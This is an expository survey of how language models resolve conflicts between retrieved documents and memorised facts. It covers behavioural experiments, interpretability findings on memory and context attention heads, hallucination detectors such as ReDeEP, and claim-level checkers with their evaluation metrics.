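Llama's exception led Jeripity Venkata to a flaw in the test. A program had drawn the false answers at random from answers of the same type, and some were absurd. In one sentence, the father of the American senator Rand Paul was Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE. In another, the director of *Breaking Bad* was John Farrow, who died decades before the series was made. A model may reject such a sentence because it is implausible, which is easier to spot when the subject is famous. Llama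 resisted on 60 questions, most of which it had answered correctly without a document, so implausibility was probably the smaller factor. Removing all 60 weakened the popularity effect in the conversational test but didn't eliminate it.

Models are less likely to know obscure facts. Because the test was not limited to facts the model remembered, part of the popularity effect may come from whether the model had any memory of the fact at all.

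Other experiments also find an effect of popularity, though not in every model. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its memory answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 gave the memory answer to about 80% of the most popular questions. Fouilhé and colleagues used false statements about capital cities and estimated each country's familiarity from how often its name occurs in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, memory answers were clearly more common for familiar countries. The relationship disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and a model trained on that much text may know even the rarer countries well. The familiarity estimates may also be a poor match for Qwen's training data, which is undisclosed.

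Whether a fact changes over time may matter more than how popular it is. Augenstein describes experiments with static facts, facts that change over time and disputed facts. Documents were less likely to change models' answers about changeable facts than about static ones, and changeability predicted this resistance better than popularity did. If this holds generally, retrieval works least well for facts that change, which are the ones people most need it for.

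Jeripity Venkata found no relation between resistance and the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, once the analysis included popularity. But PopQA's questions are mostly about settled matters, such as who directed a film. Edits to a whole entry are also a crude measure of change, because editors can revise a director's biography many times without touching the list of films.

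### What the request asks for

Most of these experiments treat the document's answer as the one a model ought to give. Sun and colleagues varied the task instead. One of their questions asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's memory answer is fishing, and a passage lists IT, medicine, engineering and trading. What counts as correct depends on the instructions:

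| Task | What the model should do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the relevant sentence from the passage | The sentence about IT and other fields |
| Document only | Answer from the passage alone | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Document and memory | Combine the passage with its own knowledge | Both answers |
| Two documents | Report what both passages support | Both answers |

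Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, one that plausibly contradicted it and one that implausibly contradicted it. The plausible contradictions were existing passages that supported the other defensible answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, following examples such as a claim that the US Navy adopted a torpedo in 1752, more than a century too early.

Contradictions between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected extraction, where the model only had to find and copy a sentence. On document-only questions, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory, even though it was told to use only the passage. Sun and colleagues' appendix shows a larger drop for Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.4% to 41.6%, although they describe GPT-5.2's as the largest among their six models.

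On memory-only questions, the opposite failure occurred, with the passage overriding the model's memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Plausibility helps a model accept a document, but also makes the document harder to ignore when the model is supposed to answer from memory.

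The paper's further test of how forcefully to word the instructions produced an exception to this pattern. Mistral-7B did better on document-only questions when the passage contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it. The main experiment had found the opposite for the same model.

Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions, using 100 questions and one false sentence for each. When told to rely only on the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini. Llama still followed the false sentence 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%. Gemini had almost always followed the document in the conversational test, so an instruction could change its default behaviour.

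These results seem to contradict the GPT-5.2 figures, since one set shows nearly perfect obedience to instructions and the other shows large failures in both directions. The models are different versions, but the materials also differ. Naming the wrong director is false but plausible, so a model told to use only the document readily repeats it. A torpedo from 1752 is absurd, so the model is more likely to resist. In the memory-only tests, a single unsupported sentence about a film competed with a settled fact, whereas Sun and colleagues used real passages about questions on which respectable sources disagree. Even when a model firmly says "yes" to one defensible answer, a good argument for another may easily change its response.

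On memory-only questions, a GPT-5.2 answer counts as an error if it doesn't match the model's earlier belief, even if a real source supports it. The score measures whether the model ignored the passage, not whether it told the user something false.

### Repetition and explanation

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the false sentence before the question in tests of the Pythia models. When the sentence appeared once, the models chose the false capital in 29% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When it appeared twice, the rate rose for every model, to between 85% and 97%, although an exact copy gives a Bayesian reader no new evidence. Further copies added little.

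Sun and colleagues lengthened the plausible contradictions in two ways. One version added reasons why the passage's answer was right, and the other repeated the passage until it was about as long. The explanations made models rely more on the text, which helped on document-only questions but hurt on memory-only ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, document-only accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% and memory-only accuracy fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. In many cases, repetition helped on document-only questions at least as much as explanation did, and it reduced memory-only accuracy less.

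When models had to report two conflicting documents, repeating the contradicting passage several times raised the share of errors in which a model gave only the contradicting answer from 23% to 48%, on average across models. A retriever that returns several copies of one press release could create the same imbalance.

### Size, further training and wording

Larger models generally answer from memory more often. Longpre and colleagues tested T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On questions that resembled the training data, the memorization ratio rose with model size from under 15% to at least 50%. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between model size and the rate of answers from memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always gave more such answers.

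Some of that trend arises because larger models can recall more facts. When given no false statement, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts in the test and the largest recalled 53%. Nearly every model above about a billion parameters could already recall the capitals and official languages, and the correlation with size was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. For the four less familiar kinds of fact, such as company founders and book authors, it was between 0.77 and 0.81.

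Model size also matters less when the false text is fluent. Of the 31 models, 27 followed the fluent passages at least 90% of the time, including Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the four exceptions were the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions.

On average, those models gave answers from memory 20.9 points more often than their base versions. The Ministral models trained for reasoning did so 5 points less often than theirs, and Qwen3's post-trained models 12.7 points less often, so the effect of later training can be hard to predict. Some individual changes were larger. On questions about book authors, post-training lowered the rate by 60 points in Qwen3-8B, while instruction training raised it by 62 points in Ministral-3-8B.

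The wording of the question had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time after the "Of course" opening. In ordinary writing "of course" tends to introduce something everyone knows, which may be why it favours memory. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 80 percentage points, while its body gives 95. Judging by the appendix, the lower figure seems to come from an experiment on the Pythia models alone, and the higher one from the test of all 31 models.

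Small models that appear to follow the text may not be responding to its meaning. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to the form "The capital of Poland is *not* London" and compared the probabilities of the two cities. In 97% of cases, the smallest Pythia model still preferred the city that the sentence ruled out. The largest preferred the named city in 9% of cases, down from 51% without the "not". The smallest model seems to have favoured whichever city the prompt named, largely ignoring the rest of the sentence.

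These prompts were raw text for the model to continue, without the formatting that marks turns in a chat, and the program allowed only ten tokens for an answer. Both choices keep the comparison equal across models. But instruction-trained and reasoning models were not designed for these conditions, so the results are a poor guide to how they behave as chat assistants.

### What explains the disagreements

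Jeripity Venkata proposes that earlier researchers were studying three situations without distinguishing them. In this account, when a document stands alone, whether the model follows it depends on the document's quality. When the model's memory is explicitly involved, the strength of that memory matters most. When the request names a source, the request determines which source the model follows.

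The proposal explains a good deal, including why name-swapping and fluent passages gave such different results, although the evidence for that part comes from other researchers. Jeripity Venkata, who didn't vary the quality of the text, summarises the earlier contrast as 47% of answers from memory for Longpre and colleagues against 96% from the text for Xie and colleagues. The 47% figure doesn't appear in the main text of Longpre and colleagues' 2021 paper, where the rates depend heavily on the dataset. The 96% figure fits ChatGPT's result with two contrary passages rather than one. Xie and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues provide better evidence, because each group changed the quality of the text while testing the same models.

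The effects of wording fit the proposal less well. The phrase "of course" adds no document, earlier commitment or source, yet it moved one model from 0% to 95%. An explicit request doesn't always determine the answer either, as GPT-5.2's results on plausible passages show. A percentage for how often a model "trusts its memory" therefore means little without the prompt and the false text that produced it.

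### From artificial conflicts to ordinary use

An experiment in which every document is false rewards a model for ignoring documents altogether. *ClashEval* avoids this by including cases in which only the document is right, and its results can show how much depends on the mix. Suppose that exactly one of the two sources is right in each conflict, and that it is the document in a share r of them. At the measured rates, GPT-4o would answer correctly with probability

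0.903r + 0.327(1 − r)

Suppose the document is right in a fraction r of the cases where it conflicts with the model's memory. A program that always copied the document would then be right with probability r. GPT-4o does better than this program only if r is below about 0.77, and Claude Opus only if r is below about 0.86. If r were 0.95, GPT-4o would be right 87% of the time, so its attempts to judge the documents would make it less accurate than copying them. The experiment can't be used to estimate r, because the researchers chose how many documents to corrupt. They warn that their error rates don't describe ordinary use.

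The rates might not carry over to real documents. Augenstein and colleagues collected real web evidence for checking claims, compared it with artificial datasets, and found that the artificial data exaggerated how often models reject a document. Models made more use of texts that closely resembled the claim and of pages from fact-checking sites, perhaps because these pages are direct and assertive. They were less faithful to long documents. However, no single feature of a document identified the cases in which a model would fail to use it. Experiments that place a one-sentence falsehood next to the question do not test the effects of these features.

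## What happens inside the network during a conflict

When the assistant answers "30 days" even though the handbook page in its prompt gives a different figure, the same network has processed both figures. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record what each part of the network computes and look for where the remembered figure overrides the one on the page.

### How the two figures reach the output

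Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a state of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this state and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

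Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add information to a token's state. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and moves information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current one. Some heads are copying heads. If one puts its weight on "45", it raises the score of "45" as the next token. A feed-forward layer works on one token's state at a time. It holds many learned patterns, each paired with an output, and adds the outputs whose patterns match the state. Much of a model's factual memory seems to be stored in these layers.

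Suppose the prompt contains the handbook page and the question, and ends with "Customers have". Early feed-forward layers add what the model learned about refunds, including the usual 30 days, to its representation of the words "refund period". Attention heads then carry the question to the last token. In later layers, some heads bring "30" to that token from the representation of "refund period", while copying heads bring "45" from the page. This example adapts the account in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about capital cities.

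Every component adds to the same state, so each final score is roughly the sum of the components' contributions. In the refund example, the prior gives "30" a probability of 60% and "45" a probability of 2%. Those are odds of 30 to 1, which correspond to a lead of ln 30 ≈ 3.4 in score. If the copying heads add 5 to the score of "45" and nothing else changes, "45" leads by 1.6 and is about five times as likely as "30". If they add only 2, "30" is still about four times as likely, and the model overrides the page.

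*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads whose outputs add up in this way when a model names an athlete's sport. Some attend to the athlete, while others attend to the words "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports at once. Heads like these would be consistent with the refund prior, which is also only a regularity.

### Readouts, knockouts and patches

The simplest method is a readout called the logit lens. It takes the state after some middle layer, applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer, and shows which answer scores highest at that point. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to find that the remembered and supplied answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. But *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts within a model's memory, warns that readouts are less reliable in early layers. Readouts from late layers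 can also differ from the output, because the final layer suppresses correct predictions, as Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. A readout also shows only that an answer is present in the state, and the model may not be using it.

Researchers test which heads the model uses by changing their outputs. In a knockout, they set a head's output to zero and measure how much the probability of "30" changes. In patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a page with 45 days in the first and 60 in the second. They then insert a head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from "45" towards "60", that head carries the figure from the page.

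Changing one component while keeping the prompt and weights fixed gives causal evidence, because any change in the answer must result from that intervention. But this evidence holds only for the prompts tested. Later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, so zeroing a head can also give them an input they would never receive in normal use.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual attention heads that determine whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. They built 62,992 prompts pairing 248 countries with false capitals, and measured how much more each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B promoted the remembered capital than the false one. One head in layer 15 stood out, and multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers giving the false capital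 from 26% to 86% and cut the share giving the remembered capital from 43% to 4%. After this change, the remembered capitals of countries that appeared often in the training data were no longer harder to override.

A negative multiplier makes the head push against the remembered city rather than just silencing it, so the result shows that one head can steer the answer, but not that memory depends on that head. Steering toward the remembered answer was harder, and amplifying the head raised remembered answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mostly promoted geographical words. The same adjustment failed on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product. On those facts, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid ones.

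Jin and colleagues traced how information travels through the network to the answer, mainly in GPT-2 XL. They used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and stopped the last token from attending to chosen words. When the model was answering from memory, blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. The false sentence was helping the model recall the true answer because it named the country.

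Jin and colleagues labelled the 5% of attention heads that did most for the remembered answer "memory heads" and the 5% that did most for the supplied answer "context heads". To rank heads more precisely, they ran the model with a placeholder instead of the false capital, copied one head's output from that run into the original run, and kept every other head fixed. They then pruned the heads that favoured the unwanted source by setting their outputs to zero. Across eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, pruning could raise the average share of answers giving the remembered capital from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share giving the supplied capital from 50.3% to 88.8%. On ordinary questions with retrieved passages, pruning improved recall of correct answers by an average of only 6.2%. They did not test how pruning affects a model's other abilities, and they warn that these heads may have other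 functions.

### Heads that change role

A labelled head can have opposite effects depending on how the false claim is written. In Gemma, a small Google model, Li, Chen and Tong (*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, 2025) tested four heads whose removal made the false capital more likely when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When the same claim came in a fluent passage, removing two of the four made the false capital less likely, by 13 and 17 percentage points.

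Removing whole layers had no more consistent an effect. The team removed each of Gemma's 26 layers in turn under three conditions: no false text, a false sentence and a fluent false passage. No layer's removal favoured the remembered answer in all three conditions.

Combining too many useful interventions could also weaken their effect. With a fluent false passage, the unmodified model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten helped on its own. The refund sum above assumed that changing one contribution leaves everything else unchanged, which is false in a real network.

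Li, Chen and Tong explain this with a two-layer model trained on two tasks, recalling facts and copying a word that followed an earlier cue. A single head in the second layer can learn both. In a conflict it gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise copies from the prompt. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes each answer. The head can find the word to copy only with help from the first layer. If a researcher removes the first-layer head, the second one turns from copying to recall, so removing both destroys the very answer that the researcher wanted to strengthen.

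JuICE ("Just Run Twice") is designed to avoid this. It first uses only four examples to select about five attention heads whose adjustment never hurts in any of the conflict types. The model then runs once unmodified while JuICE saves those heads' outputs. In the second run, JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same places. The correction therefore comes from the heads in their original state, before other changes have altered what they do.

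The table gives Gemma's average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the goal was to answer correctly from memory.

| Method | No false text | False sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
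| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The heads were identified using only questions about capitals, but the gains carried over to questions about athletes, authors and companies. This is a large advance on the single geographical head found in 2023.

Gains toward the supplied text were smaller on the type of question that matters most for the handbook. Llama 3 8B's average over five tasks rose from 43.4% to 66.8%, but the biggest gain was on completing proverbs. On questions with a swapped answer in the passage, a type introduced by Longpre and colleagues, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 35.3%, compared with 34.7% for an older method that only adjusts the output probabilities.

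### One direction that sets the balance

If a head's role depends on the state it reads, something in that state may set the role. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, using pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to ignore the context or rely on it. Both prompts contained a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", and a question about where Paris is. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task and then patched attention outputs between the two runs. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model between answering from memory and answering from the context. The answer from the context became readable only after layer 24, so the middle layers seem to carry the choice of source, and later layers fetch the answer.

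The team then looked for a single direction in the state after layer 16 that represents this choice. If h is the state and u a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

This replaces the state's component along u with a chosen amount c. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. When steered this way, with the instruction deleted from the prompt, the trained model gave the right answers from both context and memory on 83% of items, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction and no intervention. The same direction worked on 73% of items in the chat version of Llama that had not been trained on the task, much more often than instructions alone did. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

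This is the best evidence that a model has something like a general setting for which source to use. But the researchers found the direction using prompts that say which source to use, so it may mainly represent whether the model is following that instruction. The refund assistant isn't told whether the page is reliable, and the experiment doesn't show what sets the value in that case. The intervention also worked better when the model could copy its answer word for word than when it had to calculate with a figure from the context.

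### ReDeEP: detecting hallucination from internal signals

Flagging answers that depart from the documents is easier than steering, which requires deciding whether the model should follow its memory or the documents. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built a detector from two internal scores. They developed it on Llama 2 7B with RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which people had marked unsupported passages.

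The external context score measures how much the model uses the documents. For each answer token and each attention head, it averages the final-layer states of the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's state, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A head that attends to "45 days" while the model writes "45" should score high.

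The parametric knowledge score is meant to capture injected memory. It applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward layer and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, that is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the persuasion score. It is 0 when the layer changes nothing and can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a late layer shifts the readout from 70% for "45" and 30% for "30" to 20% and 80%, it scores about 0.13.

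Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in answers without hallucinations than in hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers had higher memory scores, especially in late layers. In an analysis of the hallucinations with GPT-4o as judge, the heads had attended to the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases, but the model lost the information afterwards. If that holds for the refund question, an assistant that answers "30 days" has probably attended to the "45" in the document.

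To test for causes, the researchers scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and amplified five late feed-forward layers tenfold. Correct answers were less likely after either change than after the same change to neighbouring components. This shows that correct answers depend on these heads and layers, but it is weaker evidence about how hallucinations arise naturally, because layers are not amplified tenfold in ordinary use.

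The detector combines the scores for each token t:

H(t) = α × (sum of memory scores in selected layers) − β × (sum of context scores in selected heads)

The average over the answer is its hallucination score. A second version works on chunks of text, using a separate model to compare each chunk of the answer with the passage it attended to most. The table compares the better version with the best rival detector by AUC, the chance that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a sound one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Dolly is a second set of summaries and answers based on accurate documents.

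| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best rival | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

ReDeEP ranked first in every comparison, though its lead on RAGTruth was small. Its performance on RAGTruth came mostly from the context score. For Llama 2 7B, the chunk version reached 0.710 with the context score alone and 0.618 with the memory score alone.

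The memory score is also harder to interpret. It measures how much a layer changed the prediction but not the direction of the change, so a layer that moved the readout from "30" back to "45" would also score 0.13. Feed-forward layers may be processing the document as well as recalling facts. One version of ReDeEP for Llama 2 7B uses 10 feed-forward layers, while its counterpart for Llama 3 8B uses 30 of the model's 32, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on a few late layers. These problems leave ReDeEP better supported as a way to detect hallucinations than as an explanation of what causes them.

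Sun, Zang and colleagues also used the score to try to correct the model's answers. When a token's score passes a threshold, their program multiplies the output of the copying heads by 2 or 5 and that of the selected feed-forward layers by 0.5 or 0.2. GPT-4o, the only judge, compared pairs of answers and rated the modified model's as more truthful than the unmodified model's.

### Tracing an answer to a sentence

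A reader who gets the answer "45 days" may want to know which sentence it came from. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes one sentence of the context at a time and has the model score the same answer again. For each token of the answer, it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the sentence, then adds these up. The sentence with the largest total is the likely source. In tests on Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, this method improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over earlier methods. The paper also computes the same divergence for individual attention heads and feed-forward layers to find which ones respond to the source sentence.

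This kind of attribution finds the sentence that caused an answer, which may not support it. If the handbook's line about 30-day exchanges caused the model to output "30 days" for refunds, the method should identify that line. It can miss a source that appears twice, because removing only one copy changes little. In a pure case of memory override, removing any sentence changes little, but the method still ranks one first. The accuracy tests don't cover this case because they checked only whether the top-ranked sentence was the right one.

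Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses the size of the change as the warning. A second model computes how likely each sentence of the answer is with the documents and without them:

gap = average over tokens of [log p(token | documents) − log p(token | no documents)]

A small gap suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the documents. If the handbook raises the probability of "45" from 2% to 80%, the gap is ln(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.7. If the handbook had said 30 days and raised "30" from 60% to 95%, the gap would be only about 0.5, even though the handbook would fully support the answer. The signal is therefore weakest on short factual questions, where the scoring model can answer from memory. On RAGTruth, it reached an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 per sentence, depending on the scoring model. A language-model judge was more accurate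 but needed about 47 times as much computing as the smallest scorer.

Bouke's method works on text from any model, including closed ones, because the scorer need not be the model that generated the text. For the same reason, it doesn't show what happened inside the generating model. Bouke left ReDeEP out of the comparison because it requires access to that model's internal states.

### Larger models and longer answers

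The experiments that altered heads, layers or directions used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most measured answers of only a word or two. Many of the models were base models without instruction training, which can behave very differently from an assistant. For example, when Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, the share of its answers that gave the remembered capital fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

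Evidence about what happens inside current large models during a conflict is indirect. Jeripity Venkata cites memory heads and ReDeEP's copying heads to explain how Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three other models behave, but tested the models only through their public interfaces, which return text. That explanation may be right, but other explanations also fit the outputs. After GPT-2 XL had read one true and one false sentence about a capital, it gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and Jin and colleagues' measurements suggest that it copied that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. A large model that returns to its own earlier reply could also be copying it instead of recalling the answer. Researchers could check this in two of the five models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, because their weights are public.

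Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write a long draft before they answer. If the model settles on "30 days" in the second paragraph of its draft, the final "30" may come from a copying head attending to the draft, and measurements at the final token would look like normal copying from the prompt. Researchers would have to patch the states at the point in the draft where the figure first appears, which none of these groups has done.

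Long answers are better covered, since ReDeEP and Bouke's method both work on summaries of several sentences. But RAGTruth's labels mark any unsupported text, including details the model invented, so doing well on it doesn't show that a detector recognises memory override in particular. To test this directly, researchers could take long answers where they know what the model remembered, change the figure in the document, and check whether the same heads and layers determine each sentence.

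## Checking claims against a source or the world

Most checkers compare the finished answer with a source, claim by claim, without examining the internals of the model that wrote it. Suppose the refund assistant replies: "Customers have 30 days to return an item. The returns desk is on the second floor, and the shop also refunds the delivery charge." The handbook gives 45 days, puts the desk on the second floor and doesn't mention delivery charges. A good checker should find that the handbook contradicts the first claim, supports the second and neither supports nor contradicts the third.

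To judge a whole answer, a checker has to split it into claims, find the passage relevant to each one, decide whether that passage entails the claim, and combine the results into a single verdict.

### Splitting the answer

A language model usually does the splitting. Here it should return three claims:

1. Customers have 30 days to return an item.
2. The shop's returns desk is on the second floor.
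3. The shop refunds the delivery charge on returned items.

Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the answer. If the assistant had written "It's on the second floor", the splitter would need to replace "It" with "the returns desk". Language models do this fairly well. In a hand check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that needed more context to understand.

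A splitter can also leave two claims joined. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. If the source confirms the stimulus, a checker may accept the unemployment figure as well. This fault recurred in the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

The opposite mistake is to cut off a qualifier. "Customers with a receipt have 45 days" and "customers have 45 days" are different claims, and a handbook may support only the first. The splitting step in *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) preserves negations, quantities, dates and expressions of certainty. The splitting model doesn't see the source, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.

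### Finding the passage and judging the claim

Retrieved documents often run to dozens of sentences, so RT4CHART splits them into windows of 25 sentences, each sharing ten with the next. A language model checks every claim against every window and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless. The claim is provisionally labelled contradicted if any window contradicts it, and entailed if no window contradicts it and at least one supports it. The model then reads the whole source and confirms or revises the label.

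The second reading is meant for claims whose support is scattered. In the paper's example, an answer claims that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source limits extensions to the free trial, another restricts them to new users who have verified their identity, and a third allows one extension of seven days. No two-sentence window contains all three, so the claim looks unsupported until the model reads the whole source. In the tests, though, the second reading helped RT4CHART catch more flawed answers. On one dataset, the share it caught rose from 65.5% to 71.8%, while the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85.1% to 84.5%. If the main effect of the second reading were to find scattered support, false alarms should have become rarer.

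Finding the right passage is another source of error. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks whether the papers cited in a scientific manuscript support the sentences that cite them. One small model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged 65% of 100 test citations correctly when given the dataset's own passages, and 58% when given the three best passages the system had found.

A claim can be partly wrong in a way that is easy to miss, even when the checker has the right passage. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) discusses a summary of an interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines say that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert said, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The expert disagreed about labor but accepted the point about weather. A checker can find this error only by checking the two points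 separately and reading what both speakers said.

A checker that compares numbers can reject supported claims and accept false ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. Over 29,320 test claims, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were about 3.5 times as common in the test, so the rule rejected about the same share of each. A claim can also be false even when all its numbers appear in the source. In an example from Yu, Zhang and colleagues, the source said that an illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 of them crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

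Checkers also miss changes in certainty. One article in the same collection discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and noted that the fraternity would have to establish damages. The model's answer stated as fact that it couldn't show financial harm. RT4CHART can treat a hedged sentence and a firm restatement as equivalent when they are about the same thing.

### From claims to a verdict on the answer

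Many checkers give each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the source supports it. Suppose the refund answer gets these:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| 30 days to return an item | 0.15 |
| Desk on the second floor | 0.98 |
| Delivery charge refunded | 0.40 |
| **Mean** | **0.51** |
| **Minimum** | **0.15** |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the answer passes on the mean and fails on the minimum. The mean also becomes a worse test as answers get longer. If the assistant copied five more facts from the handbook, each scoring 0.98, the mean would rise to 0.80 while the minimum stayed at 0.15. The answer would still confuse 45 days with the 30-day limit, and the customer would still be turned away. RT4CHART applies the stricter minimum rule to its labels, so a single contradicted or baseless claim fails the whole answer.

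Bouke compared the two rules using the context-sensitivity score, which measures how much the probability of a sentence depends on the documents. On RAGTruth, ranking answers by their lowest-scoring sentence gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for ranking by the mean score. On TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, the figures were 0.697 and 0.608. On a third set, of short answers to questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

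Using the minimum makes false alarms more likely in longer answers, because each extra claim is another chance for one. If its errors were independent, a checker that correctly accepts 98% of supported claims would pass a flawless answer with 30 claims only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). The minimum therefore suits short answers, or long ones that a person will review.

### Balanced accuracy and F1

Researchers test checkers on claims that people have already labelled. Many of the results below come from LLM-AggreFact, which Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled from ten datasets and which now includes eleven. Most of these datasets have more supported claims than unsupported ones, or the reverse, so a checker can score well on plain accuracy by always giving the more common verdict. In AggreFact-CNN, for example, 501 claims from news summaries are supported and 57 are not, so a checker that accepted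 every claim would be 90% accurate.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of claim:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Accepting every claim scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as tossing a coin. One commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 488 of the 501 supported claims and rejected 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. Its plain accuracy was 91%, barely above the 90% it would have scored by accepting every claim, and its balanced accuracy was 67%.

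F1 measures the quality of the flags. Precision (P) is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported, and recall (R) is the share of unsupported claims that get flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The same model flagged 34 claims, 21 of them correctly, for a precision of 62%, a recall of 37% and an F1 of 46%. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends on how common unsupported claims are. Flagging every claim would give an F1 of 19% on these 558 claims, but 67% on a dataset where half the claims were unsupported. Some papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 for unsupported claims with the F1 for supported ones.

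### Kinds of checker and what they cost

The oldest kind of checker still in use is the trained entailment model. It learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These models are small and need little compute, but their training examples rarely include a claim that contains several facts, or a fact that follows only from several sentences taken together.

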